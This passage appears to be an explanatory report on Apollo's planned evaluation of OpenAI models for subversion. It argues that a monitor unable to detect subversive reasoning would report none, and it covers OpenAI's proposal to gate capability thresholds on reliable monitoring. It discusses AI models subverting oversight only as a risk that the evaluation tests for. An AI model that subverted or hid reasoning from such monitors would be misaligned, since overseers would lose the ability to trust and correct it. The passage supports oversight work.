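- People could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The claim about training concerns the process that made the models, and the claims about tests and internal use concern how the models behave. If the claim about detection is false, the evidence for both claims about behaviour is much weaker, because a monitor that can't detect subversion will report none in either setting. That makes working detection a shared assumption, like the one in the example with ten papers, and Apollo is right to test it separately.

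OpenAI also wants detection to be central to industry-wide rules. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can reliably monitor the model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates the proposal to 30 November and notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for similar shared standards eight days earlier.

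Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects what readers can check. Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.
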